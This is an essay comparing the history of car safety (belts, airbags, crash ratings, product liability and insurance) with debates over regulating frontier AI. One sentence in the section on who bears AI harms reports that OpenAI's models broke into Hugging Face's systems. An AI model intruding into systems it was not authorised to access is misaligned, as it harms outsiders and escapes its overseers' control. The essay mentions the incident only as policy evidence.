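In 1959 Volvo began fitting its cars with the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. A single strap crosses the chest and lap, so it restrains the upper body as well as the pelvis. It fastens beside the hip, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand. People came to associate Volvo mainly with safety.

Volvo invented the three-point seat belt and did well by selling it. Competition did not make its rivals follow quickly, even though Volvo let them use the patented design free of charge. Most American cars had only lap belts until a federal standard required shoulder belts at the front outer seats in 1968.

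### How airbags caught on

Airbags did better in the market than belts had. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. In one such crash, in Virginia in March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop at a closing speed of 70 mph. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries, although one was not wearing a belt, according to *The Rough Road To Air Bags* in Invention & Technology. Mannering and Winston concluded that the market had generally worked efficiently, and that this cast doubt on the value of safety regulation.

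Demand had looked much weaker in the 1970s. General Motors planned to build a million cars with airbags, cut the plan to 150,000, built about 10,000 and gave up. It blamed a lack of buyer interest, though its officials admitted that this was partly because the company had failed to promote airbags.

Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005), a history of airbags, describes how regulation kept airbags from being abandoned before the public wanted them. Suppliers developed them largely because they expected a government standard. In 1984 the US government ruled that new cars must protect occupants automatically, with either airbags or belts that moved into place by themselves. Most carmakers would probably have chosen automatic belts, which were cheaper, but an amendment let them combine a driver's airbag with an ordinary passenger belt. Once those airbags began saving lives, buyers asked for more of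 them. European governments never required airbags, and demand in Europe rose only after people there heard about the American experience.

Albaum had been an insurance executive and a director of IIHS, which campaigned for airbags and supported his book. But his account is compatible with most of what Mannering and Winston found. He explains how airbags got into enough cars for people to hear about them, and they explain why airbags spread in the 1990s. Buyers were by then choosing airbags before the law specifically required them, which it did starting with the 1998 models.

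The government also made mistakes. Its test required airbags to protect adults who were not wearing belts, so carmakers made them inflate with great force. Until about 1997, passenger airbags killed more children than they saved. NHTSA later allowed less forceful airbags, and deaths caused by them fell. It had also expected airbags alone to prevent 20 to 40 per cent of front-seat deaths, but in 2001 it found that they reduced driver deaths by 14 per cent.

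### NHTSA's count of lives saved

Charles Kahane and James Simons estimated for NHTSA in 2024 that vehicle safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) notes that seat belts account for about half of these. NHTSA puts the total since 1968 at more than 860,000 lives saved.

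The agency cannot observe prevented deaths, so it has to estimate them from the deaths that occurred. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, an earlier report on the method, Kahane uses the example of 1,000 unbelted drivers of cars with 1960 technology, all killed in frontal crashes with other vehicles. He then adds three improvements.

| Improvement | Cut in remaining deaths | Deaths left | Lives saved |
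|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal airbag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The model starts with deaths in modern cars and works backwards, removing one improvement at a time. If 381 belted drivers died, it estimates that 510 would have died without airbags, 879 without airbags or belts, and 1,000 with older steering columns as well. The three improvements therefore saved 619 lives. The number credited to each depends on the order. If belts came first and still cut deaths by 42 per cent, they would be credited with saving 420 lives instead of 369. The claim that belts account for about half of all lives saved depends partly on the order chosen.

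The percentages come from comparisons of crash records, usually for the same model just before and just after it received a device. This is better than comparing old cars with new ones, because the drivers are more alike. But the national database includes a crash only if somebody dies, so it omits crashes in which a belt saved the only person in danger. *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* (Levitt and Porter, 1999) avoided this problem by studying people in crashes that killed someone in a different vehicle. It found belts more effective than most earlier studies had.

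### How much of this was the law?

Carmakers fitted some of this equipment before any standard required it. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) try to separate voluntary installation from installation due to the standards. For each standard, they find the share of new cars that had the device before NHTSA proposed the rule, treat that share as voluntary in every later year, and credit the standard with the rest. If 30 per cent of new cars had a device before the proposal and all new cars had it later, the standard gets credit for the other 70 per cent.

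| Year | Lives saved by vehicle technology | Credited to federal standards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 812 | 143 | 18% |
| 1986 | 8,573 | 4,370 | 51% |
| 2002 | 25,615 | 17,252 | 67% |
| 2019 | 40,099 | 27,723 | 69% |

The 2019 total is slightly below Kahane and Simons's because it leaves out some groups, such as people in heavy trucks. Simons and colleagues credit the standards with saving 552,174 lives over the whole period, or 64 per cent of the 860,000 total. NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000, overstating the result of the agency's own researchers by more than 300,000.

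Even 64 per cent may be too high. The method assumes that a device would have stopped spreading if NHTSA had never proposed a rule, but airbags suggest otherwise. If carmakers would eventually have raised the share of cars with a device from 30 to 60 per cent voluntarily, the standard would deserve credit for the device in 40 per cent of cars instead of 70. The study also errs in the other direction by counting safety features introduced in 1967 as voluntary, although some of them followed the government's requirements for the cars it bought.

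The standards were good value on any of these assumptions. The average new passenger car of 2019 carried about $2,430 worth of safety equipment beyond what every 1965 car had, and Simons and colleagues attribute about $1,600 of this to the standards. They estimate that all the equipment since 1968 cost just over $1 trillion, including extra fuel, and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. Most of that is the value placed on life and health, but the savings on losses such as medical bills, damaged cars and missed work still came to $3.7 trillion.

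The fastest gains came when states began requiring people to wear the belts their cars already had. Vehicle technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, according to Kahane, mainly because of these laws. Before that, most people ignored belts, although they were cheap and effective. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) put their use at under 20 per cent of occupants. By 2007 it was above 80 per cent. Federal vehicle rules helped to bring about the state laws, because the government had offered to drop the automatic-protection rule of 1984 if enough states passed them.

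### Ratings that no law required

Crash ratings are the closest parallel in car history to the market discipline that Daniela Amodei expects for AI. Schumacher and colleagues at IIHS estimate that improvements made in response to its ratings saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024.

For each crash test, they first compare deaths per registered vehicle in cars rated "good" with deaths in cars rated lower. If the good cars have a death rate 47 per cent lower, the effectiveness of a good rating, E, is 0.47. This is their figure for belted people in the side-impact test. The number of lives saved in a year is then:

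F × E × (current share rated good − original share rated good) ÷ (1 − E × current share rated good)

F is the number of people who died that year in the relevant type of crash. Suppose 1,000 died, and the share of cars rated good had risen from 10 to 90 per cent. The numerator is 1,000 × 0.47 × 0.8, or 376, and the denominator is 1 − 0.47 × 0.9, or 0.577. Dividing 376 by 0.577 gives about 652 lives saved.

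The division is needed because the 1,000 deaths happened in a fleet that was already safer. If no car had been rated good, about 1,733 people would have died. With 10 per cent rated good, about 1,652 would have died, 652 more than actually did.

| IIHS test | Lives saved, 1999–2024 | E, belted | E, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, moderate overlap | 24,920 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Side | 18,224 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
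| Front, small overlap, driver's side | 3,592 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Roof strength | 1,432 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Front, small overlap, passenger's side | 185 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

More than half of the people saved were not wearing belts. Better car bodies protected them even though they had declined to protect themselves.

The result depends heavily on E, which may be too high if careful people tend to buy well-rated cars. In the example above, an E of 0.30 would cut the estimate from 652 lives to 329. Schumacher and colleagues separate belted from unbelted people but do not adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight. Earlier studies that did adjust for such things mostly reached similar figures, though one found that cars rated good in the driver's-side small overlap test had only a 12 per cent lower risk than those rated poor.

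IIHS is also judging its own programme, on which insurers have spent about $600 million. To avoid claiming credit for federal rules, its researchers left out cars without frontal airbags and, once the relevant rules had appeared, cars without side airbags or electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding. Leaving them out made little difference to the total. But every rated car already had to meet the federal standards, so the study cannot show how well ratings would work without a legal minimum.

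### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

Deaths per mile had been falling for decades, as sceptics point out, but the rate rose from about 5 per 100 million miles in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966. According to Kahane's figures, deaths among people in cars and light trucks rose from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966. Part of the reason was that baby boomers were reaching driving age. They became safer drivers as they grew older in the 1970s, which would have reduced deaths even without new standards. So neither the decline before 1961 nor the rise after it is a reliable guide to what would have happened without the law.

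In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths. He used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the standards, and found that about as many had died with them. He attributed this to risk compensation, where people behave less carefully because they feel better protected. He argued that drivers and passengers became more likely to survive a crash, but that drivers had more crashes and killed more pedestrians.

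Drivers would have to change their behaviour a great deal for risk compensation to cancel out a safety device completely. If a seat belt reduces the risk of dying in a crash by 40 per cent, its wearer would have to crash about two-thirds more often to lose the whole benefit. With a smaller change in behaviour, the wearer would still lose part of the benefit.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most studies using national or local totals have found some risk compensation. Such studies can mix the effect of a device with the habits of the people who buy it, so Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device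 had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggest that drivers responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

The study had no data on speed, and only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. An airbag that prevented one injury in five could have changed that number by about three, too few to distinguish from chance. The study is a useful warning that careful drivers buy safer cars, but it is weak evidence that the devices do nothing.

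Seat belt laws provide a better test because states adopted them at different times and they changed the behaviour of millions of people. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared belt use and deaths across all American states. If belts made people drive recklessly, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen as more drivers buckled up. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that they did. Belts reduced total deaths, though by significantly less than NHTSA had estimated.

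A later team repeated the work with data up to 2019 and reached a similar result. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replication studies. Risk compensation may have reduced the benefits of safer cars, but Peltzman's claim that it cancelled them out looks wrong for seat belts, which saved more lives than any other device.

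### The same maker under two laws

A carmaker that sells in many countries may face strict crash standards in one and weak ones in another. Until 2017 Nissan sold the Tsuru, a cheap saloon designed in the early 1990s, in Mexico, and the basic version had no airbags. Latin NCAP, a programme that crash-tests cars sold in Latin America, gave the Tsuru zero stars in 2013.

In October 2016 IIHS and Global NCAP, an international road safety charity, crashed a new Tsuru into a new Versa, the cheapest saloon Nissan sold in the United States, with both travelling at about 40 mph. The Tsuru's passenger compartment collapsed, and its driver would probably have died, while the Versa's driver would probably have survived. Nissan knew how to protect people in a cheap car, and did so in the United States, where the law required it.

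The comparison is not entirely fair to the market, because the Tsuru cost less and some Mexicans may have preferred it to a safer car they could not afford. But price alone does not easily explain the difference, since the missing equipment had been standard in America's cheapest cars for almost two decades. Even after the bad rating came out, Nissan kept selling the Tsuru for about four years, and it ended production as Mexico was introducing stricter rules.

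### A promise kept on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking is a better example for people who prefer voluntary action. The system detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold more than 99 per cent of new cars in the United States promised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to make it standard on nearly all their models by September 2022. NHTSA expected this to happen three years sooner than it would through regulation. All 20 had kept the promise by the end of 2023.

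But the promise set a low standard for the brakes. A system could qualify by slowing a car by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph. IIHS and the government both raised their standards in 2024.

| | Promise of 2016 | IIHS rating of 2024 | Federal rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed in the main test | 25 mph | 43 mph | 62 mph, without touching the car ahead |
| Who has to meet it | Companies that signed | Nobody | Every maker |
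| When | By September 2022 | No deadline | By September 2029, as first issued |

Carmakers responded to the new rating within months. Only 3 of the first 10 vehicles earned a good or acceptable result, but by February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 did, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). Some of the improvement may reflect which vehicles IIHS chose, because the first 10 were all small SUVs and the later group included several luxury models.

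The federal rule also requires cars to detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' main trade body sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, arguing that it was impractical. No car has had to comply yet, so the rule's effect on deaths is unknown.

So far, the carmakers' promise and the rating have done more for automatic braking than the law has. This is an encouraging precedent for voluntary commitments like the one AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. But the carmakers' promise was easy for outsiders to check, because anyone could find out whether a new car had automatic brakes, and the companies reported each year how many of their cars did.

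### Dividing the credit

Safer vehicles explain only part of the fall in road deaths. Kahane estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 was 56 per cent less likely to kill its occupants than one from 1955, given the same driver, mileage and roads. If nothing else had changed, the death rate of 5.5 in 1966 would have fallen to about 2.4. It fell to about 1.1 by 2012, so other causes, such as better roads, less drink-driving and better emergency medicine, more than halved it again. This division is rough because Kahane's figure covers only people inside vehicles, while the death rate covers everyone.

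Some estimates of the combined effect are much larger than NHTSA's. *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* (Jensen, 2018) reports a study's estimate that all road safety measures together prevented 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015. Such totals depend on how many deaths the researchers think growing traffic would have caused without the measures.

If vehicles account for about half of the improvement, then by NHTSA's split for 2019 the federal standards account for about 35 per cent of the whole and carmakers' voluntary efforts for about 15 per cent. If a quarter of what NHTSA credits to the standards would have happened without them, the standards and the voluntary efforts would each account for about 25 per cent.

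| Cause | Rough share of the fall in deaths per mile |
|---|---|
| Federal vehicle standards | 25 to 35% |
| Safety equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily | 15 to 25% |
| Roads, drink-driving laws, medicine and other causes | About 50% |

Fully counting IIHS's ratings would raise the market's share a little, since NHTSA's count leaves out most of their effect. If the estimate for the ratings is right, they saved about 1,900 lives a year, while the technology NHTSA counts saved about 30,000 a year from 1999 to 2019. Governments also produced much of the gain in the last row by building safer roads and punishing drunk drivers. About half of the lives saved in the first two rows depended on people wearing seat belts, which most Americans did only after their states required it.

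## Harm to people who did not buy the product

Most of the people these improvements saved were inside the safer cars. They or their families had usually chosen the car and could choose a better one next time. Pedestrians and oncoming drivers have no such choice. This matters for AI because the disasters that supporters of binding rules fear most would mainly hurt people who had never used the model.

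### Heavy cars and tall bonnets

A heavy car protects the people inside it partly by increasing the danger to the people it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, compared vehicles of the same weight that had been in collisions with heavier or lighter ones. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (450 kg) heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50 per cent. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a summary of an earlier version, reports that the data covered 4.8 million collisions in eight states and that the chance of a death was about 1 in 500. The extra 1,000 pounds added roughly one death for every 1,000 collisions.

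A parent who wants to protect a family has a good reason to buy a heavy car. If the neighbours do the same, the parent loses any advantage over them, and people in small cars are worse off. The average car on American roads was about 530 pounds heavier in 2008 than in 1988. Anderson and Auffhammer estimate the cost to other people at $136 billion a year. Car prices don't include this cost, and recovering it would take a fuel tax of 97 cents a gallon.

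Pedestrians have fared worse than car occupants. In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died on American roads, 72 per cent more than in 2009, according to Streetsblog's *Safety Last* (2026). The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) projects that deaths fell to 6,732 in 2025, still 5 per cent above the pre-pandemic level.

Bigger vehicles explain only part of the 72 per cent rise in pedestrian deaths since 2009. Vehicles with tall, blunt fronts have a 43.6 per cent higher risk of killing a pedestrian than vehicles with low, sloping ones, according to Streetsblog's *Pedestrian fatalities drop again but more needs to be done* (2026). Even if every vehicle in the country had changed from a low front to a tall one over that period, deaths would have risen by only about 44 per cent. Road design, speed and distraction are among the other likely causes.

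European law has required some protection for pedestrians in new types of car since 2005. Laboratories fire artificial heads at the bonnet and artificial legs at the bumper, and measure the force of the impact. In the United States, the dummies in Standard 208 all sit inside the car, and there was no standard for protecting pedestrians when NHTSA proposed one for bonnets in September 2024. American regulators had thus overlooked pedestrians for decades, much as car buyers had.

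A safety rating can protect bystanders if their safety counts towards the score that buyers see. Since 2009 Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has included pedestrian protection in each car's overall star rating. A carmaker that wants five stars to attract buyers must also protect pedestrians, for example with a softer bonnet. But carmakers have this incentive only because the programme's organisers chose to include pedestrian protection.

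### Who bears the harm from AI

AI can harm its users, specific people who never used it, or the public at large. The market and the courts protect some of these groups much better than others.

| Who bears the harm | Example | Can they avoid the product? | Can they sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | Usually, by switching to another | Yes, and the conversation is evidence |
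| A particular outsider | A criminal clones a woman's voice to cheat her mother | No | Only if they can trace the product |
| The public at large | A model helps someone to make and release a virus | No | In theory, but nobody could pay them all |

Users have the most power, although a child or someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to judge what a chatbot is doing to them. Some outsiders also have more power than others. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face, as a technology company, could find out what had happened and whom to blame, but a small business with an infected computer usually cannot.

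### Making the maker pay

Liability is a good free-market answer to the problem of harm to outsiders. Suppose a $40 device would prevent one injury for every 5,000 cars, and each injury costs its victim $500,000. The device prevents an average of $100 of harm per car. If the victims are strangers, buyers may not pay for the device, and a maker saves $40 by leaving it out. If the maker has to compensate the victims, leaving it out costs an average of $100 per car, so the maker fits the device even if no official knows it exists.

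American courts took decades to apply this reasoning fully to cars. In the early twentieth century, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to the business or person it sold to. Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel with weak wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the weakness by inspecting it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to the people it could foresee using the car, not just to the dealer.

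The decision dealt with defects that cause accidents. It left open whether a maker must also protect people in a crash that the car did not cause, as Harold Katz had argued in 1956. A federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that makers had no such duty, reasoning that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Another disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), after a head-on crash had driven a Corvair's steering column into the driver's head. It held that makers can foresee collisions and must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

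The courts accepted Katz's theory twelve years after he published it. By then the new federal standard on how far a steering column may move backwards had been in force for two months. Liability became important later, particularly for dangers that no standard covers.

In 1969, California's supreme court let bystanders sue under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In the case, *Elmore v. American Motors*, a car with an allegedly faulty drive shaft crossed the road, hit another car and killed its driver. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers because buyers, unlike bystanders, can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker.

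Product liability law still requires a defect. A heavy pickup that works as its maker intended can kill a pedestrian whom a smaller car would only have injured. The family can sue a careless driver but will usually have no case against the manufacturer. Liability therefore does little about the $136 billion that Anderson and Auffhammer counted.

### The first AI cases

In March 2025, Sharma wrote in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that plaintiffs had had little success against technology companies. Two cases that year went better for plaintiffs.

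A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI, and his mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product-liability claims to go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. This removed the common defence that software is a service or a form of speech, not a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

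In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, ran off the end of a road in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone. The car killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside a parked car and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate its victims.

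The Tesla verdict is strong evidence that a company can be held liable when its AI product harms people who did not buy it. But the verdict took six years, even though the victims knew which car had hit them, the car's computer had recorded the crash, and the company could afford to pay.

European law will soon make such claims easier. Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Injured people can claim whether or not they bought the product, and a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove one.

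### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for deciding when liability controls a danger better than regulation does: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies know more about a risk than officials do, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. Carmakers knew more than the government in 1966, but officials could close most of the gap with a few crash tests. The gap is wider for AI, since developers built the models and can see how people use them, and this favours liability for most AI harms. For weapons, however, governments keep some of the relevant knowledge secret, and developers often cannot measure the danger, as Anthropic has admitted.

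Cars and frontier models differ most clearly in whether the company that made them could pay for the harm they cause. A single AI disaster could cost more than any developer owns. A car crash usually kills or injures a few people, and even a defect in a million cars does its damage one crash at a time, so a large carmaker can pay for the harm and has time to issue a recall before the costs ruin it.

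A company also has less reason to be careful if its victims are unlikely to sue. If only one victim in four could trace an injury to the maker, the $40 device would save the maker $25 per car instead of $100, so the maker would leave it out. A car crash leaves wreckage, a police report and a manufacturer's name, but an anonymous cyberattack may leave victims with none of this evidence.

Even a victim who identifies the model involved may lose in court, because a criminal chose to misuse it. The Cato Institute's *Products Liability* describes the traditional rule that a defendant is not liable for what other people do. But a defendant whose own conduct helped cause the injury could not escape liability just because someone else's did too. Lawyers will argue about which part of the rule applies to a developer whose model explained how to break into a hospital's computers.

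Liability seems cheaper to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to check companies whether or not they cause harm, while a court considers only the cases in which somebody alleges harm. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) develops this argument. The argument is weaker when many people use the same product, since one crash test covers every car of the same design, while courts examine injuries one by one. There are also few frontier AI developers, so checking them all would be cheap compared with the damage from one disaster, though checking every business that uses AI would cost much more.

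Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents and regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. By his criteria, a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy causes an ordinary accident, while a model that could help start an epidemic looks more like a serious hazard, such as a chemical plant.

### A harm larger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the largest harm it might cause. A court can take no more than the company owns, so the company has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than that.

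Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent. On average it saves society 0.0005 × $1 trillion, or $500 million, five times its cost. But it saves a company with only $50 billion to lose an average of 0.0005 × $50 billion, or $25 million. If the company considers only its own money, it will refuse to spend the $100 million, even if it is certain that every victim would sue and win.

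The company would need to have $200 billion at stake before the safeguard paid for itself. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth far more than that, but the problem is worse for smaller developers. This is a problem for Anthropic's proposed rules, which would exempt a start-up with a powerful model and little revenue. Such a company is the least able to pay for a disaster, so liability restrains it least. The exemption may still be right if a start-up is unlikely to have a dangerous model, but it should not rest on the idea that liability will keep small companies careful.

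The example also leaves out harm that money cannot repair. The threat of damages would do nothing to deter a disaster that killed most of the people who could bring or hear a lawsuit. Executives have reasons other than liability to avoid catastrophes, including their own survival.

### Punishing the near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use liability law to solve this problem. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Liability for AI Harms*, covers how existing law on negligence, defective products and abnormally dangerous activities could make developers take account of harm to outsiders. His boldest idea is to use punitive damages. If a company caused a modest accident through behaviour that could have led to a catastrophe, the court would make it pay for the risked catastrophe as well as the accident.

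Suppose that skipping the safeguard in the example also creates a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident costing $10 million. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident add only $1 million to the company's expected costs. The expected harm to society that the company would not pay for is about $500 million. A court could make the company pay for it by adding $5 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because 10 per cent of $5 billion is $500 million. The company can afford $5 billion, so the threat is credible and the $100 million safeguard becomes the cheaper choice.

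To calculate these damages, a court would need to know the 0.05 points and the 10 per cent, which even the developer may not know. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Here they would be 500 times the compensation, while in the Tesla case they were less than five times Tesla's share of it. The threat of punitive damages also does nothing to prevent a disaster that no smaller accident precedes.

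Weil's proposal is still the best attempt to make liability work for catastrophes. It doesn't require the state to approve anything in advance, and it rewards a company for finding precautions that regulators have never heard of. Even if the estimates it relies on were only roughly right, it would make companies more careful.

### Will insurers cover it?

Drivers can be judgment-proof too. A driver who kills a pedestrian seldom has millions of dollars, and nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, though often for small sums. AI developers could face a similar requirement. If the company in the example had to carry another $150 billion of insurance, the safeguard would on average save the insurer $75 million and the company $25 million, which together equal the cost of the safeguard. The insurer would have reason to require the safeguard or charge less to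 a company that had it.

An insurer with its own money at risk may inspect a company more carefully than an official would, and insurers have already improved cars by publishing crash ratings. But they learned from millions of crashes, and they have no comparable record for frontier models. Insurers worldwide pay roughly $150 billion for natural disasters in a bad year.

So far, insurers cover some AI risks and exclude others. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured businesses against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering some losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. Insurers can estimate how often these narrow failures happen. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI became available to American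 insurers in January 2026.

Insurers fear losses that hit many clients at once. They can cope with one client's $100 million claim if most other clients have a normal year. If thousands of clients rely on the same model and it fails for all of them on the same day, spreading the risk among them no longer helps.

Nuclear power offers a possible precedent. Since 1957 US law has required reactor operators to carry insurance. Operators now buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator thus has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the law also caps their liability, and the cap would cover less than 2 per cent of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster.

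### Lawsuits instead of rules

The idea of relying on lawsuits alone came up early in the American debate about AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, asked "Why don't we just let people sue you?", according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company. He distrusted the alternative, a new agency, because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee.

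Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he thought people could already sue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told Hawley that lawsuits would make many lawyers rich but be too slow, since a case can last a decade or more. He added that existing law had gaps. For example, it covered individual falsehoods but not a foreign government producing billions of them. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and said that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit was a powerful tool.

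Hawley and Marcus both had a point. The Tesla case took six years, but Congress has passed no general AI safety law in the three and a half years since the hearing. Marcus was not trying to remove lawsuits, and he shared Hawley's worry about agencies being captured by the companies they regulate. He warned at the hearing that rules could look impressive, achieve nothing and keep out small competitors (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). He still wanted developers to make a safety case to outside scientists before releasing a product, with further checks afterwards.

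The argument returned in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for help to slow frontier development. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March and now chair of his science and technology council, told them to slow down on their own if they wished. Constantin reports that Sacks objected to an antitrust exemption and to any approval process that would replace product liability. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, also argued that companies should be liable for the damage they cause and attacked regulation. He later said the policies OpenAI and Anthropic were promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

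Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agreed with Lonsdale about liability but saw no reason for it to exclude regulation, since aviation has both. He quoted Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who gave cars, drugs and finance as further examples. In Marcus's view, Hawley had by then also come to favour both liability and regulation.

Economic theory supports Marcus here. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that regulation can fail because officials know too little, and that liability can fail because companies escape suits or cannot pay. Since they fail for different reasons, using both is generally better than using either alone. Each can also make the other more effective. For instance, the incident reports that California and New York require from developers might give victims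 evidence they could not find themselves.

Sacks's narrower worry, that approval could replace liability, is more serious than Marcus allows. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks most lawsuits over its design. Federal car standards can also block lawsuits, despite the clause in the 1966 Act that preserves them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because the government had deliberately let makers choose other forms of protection. But Anthropic's own framework says that compliance should not protect developers from lawsuits. Congress could write that into law, and *Geier* suggests that the wording should be very clear.

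In *The Real AI Fear*, Wall Street Journal columnist Andy Kessler (2026) offers evidence from cars that liability alone is powerful. BMW and Mercedes won German approval in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but in 2026 both paused them and went back to systems that the driver must supervise. The companies blamed costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash during eyes-off driving and the driver for a crash with a supervised system.

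If he is right, the threat of lawsuits made two large companies more cautious than their regulator required. But that threat may have done more to change who pays for crashes than to reduce the number of crashes. A driver who trusts a supervised system too much can still kill a pedestrian, as the Tesla case shows.

AI companies could protect themselves in a similar way if the law held only their users liable. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, argues, much as Chisholm does, that existing law already covers people who use AI to commit fraud or violate civil rights. But victims will rarely get compensation from an anonymous criminal abroad.

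Some opponents of new AI laws do not want to rely on today's courts either. Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote the argument about driverless cars and the invisible graveyard, has called for a federal moratorium on new state liability rules for AI. He argues that conflicting rules would hurt small developers, that judges lack technical expertise, and that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for AI. The Institute for Law & AI replies that he underestimates the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Courts also had no settled idea of reasonable care in car design when Larsen sued General Motors, and they developed one by deciding cases. A moratorium without a federal safety law would slow that process and leave bystanders with no regulator to protect them.

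## Whether AI can be crash-tested

A court deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care needs some way to tell how safe the developer's model is, and insurers and regulators need one too. For cars, much of this information comes from crash tests, in which a laboratory destroys one car to learn how well hundreds of thousands of identical ones will protect the people inside. If nobody can test a frontier model in a similar way, regulators would have nothing to measure under a law that copied the car standards.

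### What one crash can tell an engineer

Crash tests work because engineers understand the physics. The energy a car has to absorb rises with the square of its speed, so a crash at 56 km/h, the top speed in Standard 208's main frontal test, involves almost twice as much energy as one at 40 km/h. A passenger compartment that survives the faster crash should survive the slower one too. Engineers also know that other factors, such as the car's weight and the strength of its frame, affect the result, and that its color doesn't.

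A car that passes a severe crash test can still be unsafe in a mild crash. Early passenger airbags passed the government's test but killed children in minor collisions. NHTSA later added tests with child-sized dummies.

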